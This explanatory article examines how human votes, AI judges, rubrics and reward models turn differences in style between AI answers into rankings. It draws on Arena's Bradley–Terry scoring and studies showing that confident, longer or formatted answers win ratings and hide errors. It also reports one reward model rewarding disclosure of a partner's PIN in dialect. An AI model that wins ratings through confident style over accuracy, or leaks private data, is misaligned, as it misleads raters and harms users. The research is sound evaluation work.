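# How ratings and rubrics turn differences in style between AI outputs into rankings

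## How does a choice between two answers become a ranking?

Language models are programs that write text in reply to a request, or prompt. Hundreds of them compete for users, and the people who buy, study and build them want to know which are better. Answers to arithmetic problems are easy to judge because a checker can compare them with the correct ones. But most requests, such as those for a holiday plan or an explanation of a tax form, have no single correct answer, so evaluators ask people or other AI models to judge the replies, then convert the judgements into scores. Public leaderboards rank models by these scores, and developers use the same kind of score to train new models.

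Anyone who judges an answer sees its substance and style together, so a single score mixes the effects of both. Substance is what the answer says: whether it is correct, relevant and useful. Style, or form, is how the answer presents that content, through length, headings, lists, bold text, emojis, tone, confidence and choice of words. A model can therefore rise in a ranking because its answers became better, more attractive, or both.

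### Two answers with the same facts

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. One model replies in plain prose:

> Lower the egg into boiling water. Six minutes gives a soft yolk and ten minutes a hard one. Then put the egg in cold water to stop the cooking.

Another model gives the same facts in a different form:

> Great question! Here's how to get the egg you want. 🥚
>
> **Boiling times**
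> - **Soft yolk:** 6 minutes in boiling water
> - **Hard yolk:** 10 minutes in boiling water
>
> **Afterwards**
> - Put the egg in **cold water** to stop the cooking.

In a pairwise vote, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The two answers, with a label on the preferred one, form a preference pair. On a rating scale, the rater marks each answer separately, say 7 and 8 out of 10. The marks roughly measure the gap between the answers, but only if all raters use the scale the same way. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a grader (a person or an AI model) decides whether the answer meets each one. A rubric for the egg question might award points for the soft-yolk time, the hard-yolk time and the cold water, in which case both answers get full marks. If the rubric also includes a criterion for clear organisation, the formatted answer may score higher.

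The judgements can come from human raters, either volunteers on a public website or paid workers following written instructions. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so evaluators also use AI judges, which are language models instructed to compare or score other models' answers. Developers can also train a reward model on many preference pairs so that it can score any answer, including answers that no person has read. In preference training, developers adjust a language model to produce answers that raters, a reward model or an AI judge prefer, so whatever influences those preferences can also shape the next model.

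### How Arena collects votes

The best-known public collection of human votes belongs to Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. Visitors can vote for one answer, press "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation until they can pick a winner. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its designers chose pairwise votes because they saw no easy way to get so many strangers to apply one rubric consistently.

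By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from roughly 90,000 users. Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 lists 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026). A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

Arena excludes some votes before it calculates the ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter for over-represented prompts, which discards around 10% of votes, and another for conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. A third filter removes voters whose choices look arbitrary. Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from one-to-one chats that the site converts into battles. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left of the screen, and models from the same company as the one that answered earlier in the conversation. It now corrects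 for both biases.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A raw win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. To allow for the strength of the opposition, Arena uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

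where exp is the exponential function. Equal strengths make the exponent zero and the probability one half. As a pulls ahead of b, the probability climbs towards 1 without reaching it. The formula is easier to handle in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss. The odds that A beats B are exp(a − b), so the gap in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds. A model that wins 60% of its votes against an opponent has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and a lead in strength of ln 1.5, about 0.405.

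To find the strengths, a computer starts with a guess for each model and calculates how probable the formula makes each recorded vote. It then adjusts the strengths to make the full set of votes as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. At the solution, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Surprising votes affect the strengths most. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, the prediction is off by 0.95 when the model loses, compared with 0.05 when it wins.

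The basic formula cannot represent ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the workaround, which counts a decisive vote as two games with the same result and a tie as one win and one loss. Arena also weights the battles so that models that appear often do not dominate the fit.

Arena used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, before it switched to Bradley–Terry. Michigan Engineering (2025) notes that Elo has settings for how much one win or loss changes the rankings, so the order of the models depends partly on which settings the leaderboard's operator chooses. Chiang and colleagues made the switch because Bradley–Terry strengths are better for statistical estimation.

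### From strengths to points and ranks

Leaderboards show the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess. Arena converts each strength from a natural to a base-ten logarithm of odds by dividing it by about 2.303, then multiplies it by 400 and adds a constant. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, the constant puts one reference model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114 points. Any other constant would give the same ranking, because the formula uses only differences between models. A score of 1,500 therefore has meaning only relative to the other scores on the board, and it doesn't measure how many answers were correct. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one in favor of the leading model.

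| Lead in points | Expected share of votes, ties aside |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 14 | 52% |
| 34 | 55% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Each score is an estimate from a limited sample of votes, so Arena shows a margin of error beside it. LMArena's released ranking code computes 95% confidence intervals, meaning that if the votes were sampled many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. Arena used to compute these intervals by repeatedly redrawing the votes at random and refitting the scores each time. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computing.

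Arena used to set a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so models with overlapping intervals often shared a rank. It now gives each model a unique rank by score alone and shows a "rank spread" beside it, which is the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. The best rank is the one the model would have had under the old rule. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds this model's lower limit.

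The spread can be wide. On Arena's board on 18 November 2026, an OpenAI model and a Moonshot model both had 1,485 points. The OpenAI model had 43,925 votes, a margin of 4 points either way and a spread from 13th to 34th place. The Moonshot model had 3,995 votes, a margin of 10 points and a spread from 9th to 50th.

### One number per model

A vote for the formatted egg answer counts only as a win, whether the voter found the list easier to follow while cooking, liked the friendly opening, or pressed the wrong button. Because the basic fit gives each model a single strength, it cannot distinguish being better informed from being better presented.

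Giving each model a single number also puts the models in one order, even when the votes don't support one. For example, with 100 votes on each pair, A might beat B by 60 to 40 and B might beat C by 60 to 40, while A and C split their votes evenly, perhaps because C has a layout that appeals to people who find A dry. From the first two results, the formula would predict odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for A against C, or 69% of the votes. The best fit to all the votes puts A 23 points above B and B 23 points above C. It predicts 53% for A against B, 53% for B against C and 57% for A against C. None of these predictions matches the actual results, but the ranking doesn't show the mismatch.

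Chiang and colleagues know that real votes need not follow the formula, so they compute confidence intervals that remain valid when it is only approximate. These intervals give a reliable margin of error for the best single score, but they don't recover the voters' reasons, which that score leaves out.

Huang and colleagues point out that the same formula underlies reward models. In a reward model, each answer has its own strength, given as a score, and developers train the model so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer raters preferred. If formatted answers win 60% of the votes in pairs that are otherwise equal, a reward model that fits those votes well will score the formatted answer about 0.405 higher.

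### How style turns into points

In the egg example, suppose the two models' answers are equal in substance on every question, but one model always writes plain prose and the other always uses formatting. If voters choose the formatted answer 60% of the time, its odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The base-ten logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, and multiplying that by 400 gives about 70. The formatted model is therefore rated about 70 points higher entirely because of its style.

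The plain model might then improve enough in substance that it would lead by 30 points, and win about 54% of the votes, if both models wrote in the same style. If the effects of style and substance add up, the formatted model still leads by 70 − 30 = 40 points and should win about 56% of the votes, despite its weaker substance.

Adding points for formatting to points for substance assumes that formatting always counts the same amount. It may matter a great deal between two equally good answers and very little when one is plainly wrong. The example also doesn't show whether the voters made a mistake. Some of the 70 points reflect a real benefit to readers if the list saved them time, but not if they took a tidy layout as a sign of expertise. The advantage also depends on how rival models format their answers. If the plain model adopted the same formatting, the 70-point advantage would disappear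 and the plain model would lead by 30 points because of its better substance.

Sixty per cent is an illustrative figure, but much smaller effects would matter at the top of a leaderboard. On Arena's board of 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. A 7-point lead means winning about 51 votes in 100. The top fifteen models were within 34 points of one another. A style that won just 52% of the votes between otherwise equal answers would be worth 14 points, enough to move a model from fifteenth place to fifth on that board. The 70 points in the egg example would have spanned the top seventy places on the board from four days earlier. These gaps are weak evidence of how much style contributed to the scores, because Arena's default text scores already include a statistical adjustment for style. Arena also publishes scores without the adjustment.

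### Two votes out of 57,477

When scores are close, a ranking can also depend on a few votes that happened to be cast. Huang and colleagues took a historical release of 57,477 Arena votes and looked for the fewest they could remove to change first place. They couldn't test every combination, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm the effect. Removing two votes was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top.

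In both of those votes, a leading GPT-4 version lost to a far weaker model, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Such upsets have a large effect on the fitted scores. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, which rated the GPT-4 answer clearly more useful both times. That is only one AI judge's opinion, though the gap in rank supports it. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that perhaps such voters "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention".

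The headline figure describes a worst case. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, nearly 600 of them, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials, a check that The Decoder's report omits. Under the older ranking rule, which let models with overlapping intervals share a place, changing the top group required removing 29 well-chosen votes. Most of the fragility came from how close the leaders were. Overturning the leader required removing 38 votes when the second-placed model was excluded from the data, and 63 when the second to fifth were all excluded. A ranking of NBA teams was similarly fragile, as removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

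Rankings from AI judges were not clearly more stable, since dropping 9 of 49,938 AI verdicts on Arena conversations was enough to change the leader. The most stable ranking came from MT-bench, where changing the leader required dropping 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to MT-bench's 80 carefully designed questions and its expert annotators. MT-bench also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them.

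More votes and better filters help against misclicks and inattentive voters, but not against a steady preference for a style. If the formatted egg model wins 60 of 100 votes, the 95% interval for its lead runs from roughly 3 to 144 points. With 6,000 wins in 10,000 votes, it runs from about 64 to 77, so the extra votes only make the estimate of style's effect more precise. The removal test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because someone would have to delete 2,000 of the formatted model's wins, a fifth of all the votes, to bring the two models level.

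## Do people rate an answer higher when only its style changes?

The 60% in the egg example was invented. To measure a real figure, an experimenter would have to show people two answers that differ only in style, which is hard to arrange. Telling a model to write more confidently also changes which facts it mentions, and a longer answer usually contains more information. Most experiments on human raters therefore change the substance a little along with the style, and the larger that unwanted change is, the less the result can be trusted.

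### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) includes one of the most direct tests of confident wording. The researchers had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and added instructions about style that the raters could not see. One instruction told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. A third asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms. A baseline had no style instruction.

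The models produced 1,500 answers. Hosking and colleagues recruited crowdworkers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One group scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5. Another marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The authors then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the actual number of errors.

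| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the authors in every row. The authors reported errors at eleven times the crowdworkers' rate in assertive answers, but at less than twice their rate in cautious ones. From cautious to assertive answers, the authors' rate roughly doubled, while the crowdworkers' rate fell by more than two thirds. Crowdworkers reported about as many errors in answers with complex language as in those with simple language.

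The substance did change in this experiment. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe in its assertive mode, but in its cautious mode it gave a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and described ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The error figures exclude refusals, so the remaining cautious answers may cover an easier or harder set of requests than the other answers.

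Comparing the two counts within each row avoids much of this problem, because it shows what share of the errors people noticed. The comparison does depend on the authors' own checking, and they knew what they were testing. If they split their 300 answers evenly across the five conditions, each percentage in the last column is based on about 60 answers, so 20.3% is about 12 errors and 12.5% is about 7 or 8. The direction of the effect is believable, but the exact ratios are not reliable. The error rates also come from 2023 models.

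Assertive answers scored slightly above the baseline for overall quality, and cautious ones scored lowest. Across all the answers, the ratings for assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation. Hosking and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether confidence makes an answer look better or better answers sound more confident. Part of the penalty for caution may be fair, since someone who wanted a recipe for sloe gin has good reason to mark down an answer without one.

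### Mistakes of fact against mistakes of form

Even a rater who notices an error has to decide how much it matters. In an earlier part of the same work, Hosking and colleagues took 900 answers, most from models given no instruction about style and the rest written by people. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error and another gave overall scores. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each type of error took off the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request took off the most, while factual errors and misreporting information from the request took off much less.

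Factual errors lowered ratings only a little, perhaps because raters didn't mind them or perhaps because they didn't notice them. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations, because crowdworkers also supplied the error labels. If they missed as many errors here as they did in the later experiment, many answers labelled as accurate contained errors, and the regression would underestimate how much errors lower ratings.

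In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) avoided the labelling problem by preparing machine-written answers with deliberate faults, so they knew which ones contained factual errors, which were too short and which had bad grammar. They asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare the answers. Those with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or ungrammatical.

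This experiment varied substance in some answers and form in others, so it measures a trade-off between the two and doesn't isolate the effect of style. The result depends on how serious each planted flaw was, since a slightly wrong date may be a smaller fault than a page of broken sentences. Shortness is also an imperfect example of a stylistic flaw, because a short answer may leave out something the reader needs. Grammatical mistakes allow a cleaner comparison because they can leave every fact intact.

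As a remedy, Wu and Aji proposed the Multi-Elo Rating System, in which a judge compares two answers on each quality separately. Each quality has its own table of Elo ratings, the chess-style scores that Arena once used. If the formatted egg answer claimed that a soft yolk takes ten minutes, it might win on language and lose on accuracy, and the system would show both results instead of merging them into one score. Separate ratings significantly improved AI judges' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers.

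A separate question about accuracy can't help a person who hasn't spotted the error, which may be why crowdworkers gained so little. Another possible reason is that a rater who likes the look of an answer may also give it a higher score for accuracy, even when that score is separate. As an attention check in their experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were no less likely to be true, and the researchers had told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an overall opinion of an answer, which then affects how they judge everything else about it.

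Asking people separate questions does have some effect on how they rate answers. When workers had to check for a list of errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected those errors more closely than the scores of workers who never saw the list. The list changed what they paid attention to, even if it gave them no new knowledge about the subject.

### What raters read before they choose

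Raters can see an answer's tone, length and layout almost at once, but checking a fact takes effort and sometimes a search elsewhere. A rater who works through many answers has a reason to rely on what is easy to see. The agreement figures in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment fit this account. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, workers' agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal, which is easy to see, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

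de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters actually read. They recruited 300 people through Prolific and gave each of them ten pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. A blur covered the text, and participants had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. The software recorded where the cursor went and how long it stayed there.

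Many participants didn't finish reading. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. They went back to the chosen answer in 38.4% of cases and the rejected one in 25.4%. Of those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check before submitting.

These patterns suggest that raters often make up their minds partway through and then confirm the choice. If so, they could easily miss a mistake in the last lines of an attractive answer or a good point at the end of a dull one. But it is unclear whether people stop reading an answer because they have already rejected it or reject it partly because they have read less of it. An early decision is sometimes sensible, for example when one answer is obviously off topic.

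Skimming did not visibly harm the ratings in this study, since pairs of raters who agreed had read about as much of the text as pairs who disagreed. Agreement is a weak test of accuracy, though, because two people who miss the same error will agree. De Langis and colleagues also left out the longest tenth of the material, and the remaining answers averaged around 140 words. They did not measure how people skim the much longer answers that many models now give.

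The evidence supports parts of the explanation that style is easier to judge than facts are to check, but it doesn't directly show that an attractive style makes people check less. De Langis and colleagues measured incomplete reading, and Hosking and colleagues measured missed errors, which were more common in assertive text. Neither team recorded whether raters looked anything up or how long that took. De Langis and colleagues also did not vary style, and they blurred the words until the cursor reached them, so they couldn't observe a first impression of tone.

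### A longer explanation for the same answer

Experimenters can come closer to changing only style by keeping the answer fixed and varying the explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and short trivia questions. They first recorded the model's answer and the probability it assigned to that answer. They then had the model write nine versions of the explanation, combining three lengths with three degrees of expressed certainty. The 179 participants read the explanations and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

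Participants' confidence rose when the explanation was longer or its wording expressed more certainty. The extra text did not make the answers more accurate or help people tell right ones from wrong ones. The answer stayed constant, but the content of the explanations did not, since a longer one can include additional reasons. Participants judged whether an answer was correct rather than which version they preferred, so the result applies to votes only if people favour answers they believe.

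Steyvers and colleagues then tested what happens when confident wording is justified. They selected explanations whose degree of certainty matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, so the model sounded unsure when that probability was low. People then judged the answers more accurately and were better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Tone can therefore be informative, and trusting a confident answer more is not necessarily a mistake. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the models sounded confident because they were instructed to, whether or not they had the facts right.

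*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers with and without an explanation. When the model's answer was correct and cited no sources, 78.2% of participants' final answers agreed with it if it included an explanation and 67.2% if it did not. Explanations also led people to accept more wrong answers, and to think better of a response whether or not it was correct. One participant complained that "One sentence answers felt incomplete". Because an explanation adds content, these results can't show a preference for style alone, but they do show that people can be more satisfied with an answer that is no more accurate.

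The effect doesn't appear in every study. The preliminary experiment in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found no significant change in trust when an AI planner added explanations to plans of equal correctness. People may mainly care whether a plan works, as the paper suggests, or the effect may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

### Warmth and the situation

Friendliness is easier to add without changing the facts, although the two are still not fully separate. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) built two versions of NAVI, a chatbot that guided people across a map to an embassy. Both versions followed the same route step by step, but one was warm and encouraging and the other was brief and businesslike. Each participant used only one version.

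People who used the friendly version were significantly more satisfied with the communication and found the embassy more often. That version also added remarks about nearby landmarks to build rapport, and it repeated instructions when a user seemed confused. The repetition was practical help, which might explain some of the difference in success. A third group received plain written directions with no chatbot and did best.

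The cleanest change of tone was in a 2018 study by Liu and Sundar, in which a chatbot's health advice stayed the same and only its opening line of sympathy or empathy varied. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes the study in its review of earlier experiments on how people want assistants to communicate. People who read the dialogue as a transcript found the chatbot more caring after it expressed sympathy or shared feeling, but there was no overall effect among people who chatted with it themselves.

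Other studies in the review also found that the effect depended on the situation. Cox and Ooi (2022) found that people who looked at screenshots considered a formal chatbot more appropriate only when it asked about their medical history. When people used a live version, they found the casual style warmer, and nothing else differed. In Yu and colleagues (2025), a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision when they were dining with friends, but not when they were eating alone. August and colleagues (2024) found that plain-language research summaries were easier and more valuable for newcomers to the topic, while readers who knew the subject rated all the versions about the same.

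A single number for the value of warmth or length would hide this variation and combine ratings from people who read a stranger's conversation with ratings from people who needed the answer themselves. Most of these experiments also asked about warmth, comfort or appropriateness, but a person can find one chatbot more caring and still vote for the other because it gets to the point.

### Equal marks and a clear favorite

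More recent comparisons are closer to a vote between answers, but they control substance less tightly. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers from systems that search for documents before they reply. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but many participants preferred the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. Clarity is largely a matter of style, but detail and practical advice are partly substance, so participants may have been choosing one kind of usefulness over another.

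Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) found in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* that people's marks for the parts of a piece of work differed from their verdict on the whole. They studied comments on short stories that contained subtly ableist language, which treats disabled people as lesser or in need of fixing. GPT-4o wrote one set of comments. The other set came from disabled annotators, whose remarks the researchers combined with some help from GPT-4o and edited by hand. Both sets picked out phrases, explained the problem and suggested corrections.

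Just over 100 other disabled people then judged both sets in random order, believing that AI had written both. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with the two sets equally, at an average of 72.3%. Their agreement didn't differ significantly for the phrases, the explanations or the corrections. But when asked for an overall favorite, 43.9% chose the AI comments, 23.4% chose the human ones and 32.7% had no preference. Of those with a preference, 65% chose the AI comments, which would be a lead of about 110 points on Arena's scale.

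Smith and colleagues attribute the preference to style and structure. The AI comments used short sentences and neutral wording, and the AI analysis of each story was a bulleted list with labels for the problem and the alternative. The human analysis was an essay with firmer moral judgements. Participants praised the AI comments as consistent and easy to read, though some found them sterile. Participants also valued the emotional depth of the human comments. The AI comments hedged more, with phrases such as "may reinforce stereotypes", so in this study participants preferred the less assertive comments.

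The researchers attribute the preference to style, but this is their interpretation, because they did not hold the content constant. The human and AI comments flagged different phrases and proposed different corrections. Some participants complained that the human corrections didn't match the explanations beside them. That is a fault in the content, and marking explanations and corrections separately could miss it. A stricter test would put the human comments into the AI's bulleted format, rewrite the AI comments as an essay and ask people to choose again. None of the other experiments isolated layout either, so they don't show how many votes the egg answer's bold text and bullets would win by themselves.

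## Who are the raters, and what are they told to reward?

In the study of comments on ableist language, the result depended on whether the researchers asked readers about single sentences or the whole text. Anyone who compares AI outputs also has to choose a question and people to answer it, and both choices help define what counts as a good output before anyone votes.

### Three sets of instructions

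Arena gives its voters no criteria. They may prefer an answer because it is correct, short, warm or well laid out, and they don't have to say why. The ranking therefore depends on the tastes of whoever visits the site, including their taste in style.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on people's rankings of answers. OpenAI wrote detailed criteria for the project. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and for the final evaluations they looked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless.

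Some of the guidelines for those evaluations concerned style. Labellers had to favour clear language, mark down "overly long or rambling answers", and reward kindness, respect and consideration towards other people. OpenAI also gave an example of hedging to avoid. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model shouldn't reply that "It's not totally clear", because the premise is false and a good answer corrects it. When a request was too confusing to answer, labellers had to reward a model for asking what the user meant. The published excerpt has no rule about headings, lists or bold text.

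OpenAI also ranked the criteria, asking labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose someone asks about the dose of a painkiller, and one answer is thorough but slightly wrong while another is curt and correct. A labeller could pick the thorough answer under the training priorities but should pick the curt one under the evaluation priorities. If the question were about boiling an egg, the thorough answer could win in both cases, because the evaluation guidelines allowed a much more helpful answer to beat a slightly more truthful one outside high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

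In borderline cases, labellers asked themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". The question leaves the decision to their taste, but a labeller who pictures a customer assistant will probably expect politeness.

In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied tools that imitate a user's writing, and they asked raters narrower questions. Raters saw a sample of an author's work, a request, and two replies from the same AI model. The model had received a sample of the author's writing for only one of the replies. Raters chose which reply better covered the requested content, which better reflected the author's style, and which they would use to develop a response of their own, and they could also answer "both" or "neither". The style question didn't favor any particular length or tone, so a blunt reply could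 win if the author was blunt.

| Task | Length | Tone | Hedging | Layout | Left to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena vote | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | Everything |
| InstructGPT evaluations, 2022 | Not overly long or rambling | Kind and respectful | Correct false premises, and ask about confusing requests | No rule in the published excerpt | Which answer they would want from a customer assistant |
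| Personalised writing, 2025 | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule | What counts as the author's style, and which reply they would use |

### How OpenAI chose its labellers

When guidelines leave room for taste, it matters who the raters are. OpenAI hired its contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers by overall quality. Ouyang and colleagues compared these judgments with their own labels and used 75% agreement as a rough cutoff.

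This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but it also lets the researchers' preferences affect the data in a second way. A careful candidate who disliked the answers the researchers liked would have been less likely to be hired, even if the disagreement was about style.

Nineteen of the labellers answered a voluntary survey. Three quarters of them were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. At least 96% of the prompts and other instructions in the dataset were in English. One guideline asked labellers to think internationally, for example by not assuming that "football" means the American game, but they could only apply it to differences they knew about.

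### Agreement on content and on style

The choice of raters matters partly because people disagree about style. In the study of personalised writing, three annotators judged 396 pairs of replies. Their agreement was 0.779 on content, 0.641 on style and 0.400 on which reply they would use, where 1 means they always gave the same answer.

The content question had four possible responses and the others had five, so people who guessed at random would agree 25% of the time on content and 20% on the rest. A simple correction, which subtracts chance agreement and divides by the largest possible gain over chance, gives about 0.71 for content, 0.55 for style and 0.25 for use, so the order stays the same. The order also held when the annotators judged 129 of the pairs again a month later, with agreement of 0.736 for content, 0.615 for style and 0.385 for use. Jangra and colleagues conclude that preferences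 about personalised writing differ between people and also within one person.

"Both" was the most common response to all three questions, which makes high agreement more likely by chance. The annotators chose one reply over the other in only 91, 35 and 43 of 396 cases. Two people who each answered "both" at random 80% of the time would agree in at least 64% of cases. Agreement on content may also be high partly because the two replies, written by the same model to the same request, were similar.

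The style question was also easier than an Arena voter's, since the annotators had a sample to compare the replies with. Of the three questions, the one about which reply they would use is most like an open vote, and the annotators agreed least on it.

### Separate rankings for 115 Arena users

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tested how well Arena's overall ranking reflects individual voters' preferences. They used a public release of votes from 2023, which covers 13,383 users, and selected the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked the models separately for each of these users and compared each ranking with the one based on everyone's votes. They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

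The average correlation between an individual user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. With Elo ratings, the average was 0.43, and individual correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.90. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most of these users and misleading for some.

Some of the difference is probably noise. The average user submitted 59 different prompts, and the data covered about 20 models, so each model appeared in about six of that user's battles. A user with 25 votes saw each model only two or three times. A model that a user prefers 60% of the time on average could easily win only two of its six battles, or as many as five, so even people with identical tastes would end up with different rankings.

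The gap between the two averages also suggests noise, since both methods used the same votes. If a model has won all of its few battles for one user, its estimated strength under Bradley–Terry can grow towards infinity. Elo starts every model at the same rating and here moved it by at most 32 points per battle, so a lucky streak had less effect. Gârbacea and colleagues instead think that Bradley–Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo smooths away. Researchers could test the two explanations by splitting each user's votes in half and checking whether one half predicts the other better than everyone else's votes do.

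Gârbacea and colleagues tried to predict each user's individual ranking from the topics and writing style of that user's prompts. Their prediction error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than if they had given every user the average ranking. But they measured this on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction models, so the gains are probably overstated.

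Even if the difference in rankings is real, it may not reflect different tastes in style. The study looked at whether users wrote formally or in fragments, but didn't measure whether they liked bullet points in the answers. A user who mostly asks about programming may rank a model highly because its code works.

### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose that 60 of every 100 voters prefer formatted answers and 40 prefer plain prose. They compare the two egg answers, and each group votes for its preferred style nine times out of ten. The formatted answer gets 54 votes from the first group and 4 from the second, or 58 in total.

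| Voters | Share of votes for the formatted answer | Its lead on Arena's scale |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 who like formatting | 90% | 382 points |
| The 40 who like plain prose | 10% | −382 points |
| All 100 | 58% | 56 points |

Nobody in this example has a mild preference for formatting, but the combined lead of 56 points is the same as if each person chose the formatted answer 58% of the time.

The result also depends on which readers the site attracts. If 60 liked plain prose and 40 liked formatting, the formatted answer would trail by 56 points, even though neither the answers nor any reader's tastes had changed.

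The average is useful if a company has to give everyone the same answer, because it shows that formatting will please more of the original 100 voters. But a company that can offer a choice of styles needs to know how the voters' preferences differ, which the average hides.

### Whose English counts as good?

When a group contributes few examples to the preference data, its way of writing can affect the scores even if nobody meant to judge it. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, looked for this effect in 17 reward models. They compared African American Language with what they call White Mainstream English, the variety that Americans usually treat as standard. African American Language is a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, with its own grammar and pronunciation.

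The researchers took 1,843 preference pairs in mainstream English and used software rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language. The rules change grammar and spelling but aim to preserve meaning, so the rewriting comes close to changing only style. The researchers checked how often each of 17 reward models scored the preferred answer higher. All 17 did worse on the rewritten pairs, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

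One reward model correctly gave a higher score to a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that revealed a PIN.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the two versions of each answer. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But for 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference.

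Awkward rewriting may explain some of the penalty and some of the loss of accuracy. In an earlier test of the spelling rules, linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the rewritten text 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The human-written texts are also limited as evidence, because most were social media posts with no prompt, which is unusual material for a reward model. The study gives good reason to suspect a bias against the dialect, but the size of that bias in ordinary conversations remains uncertain.

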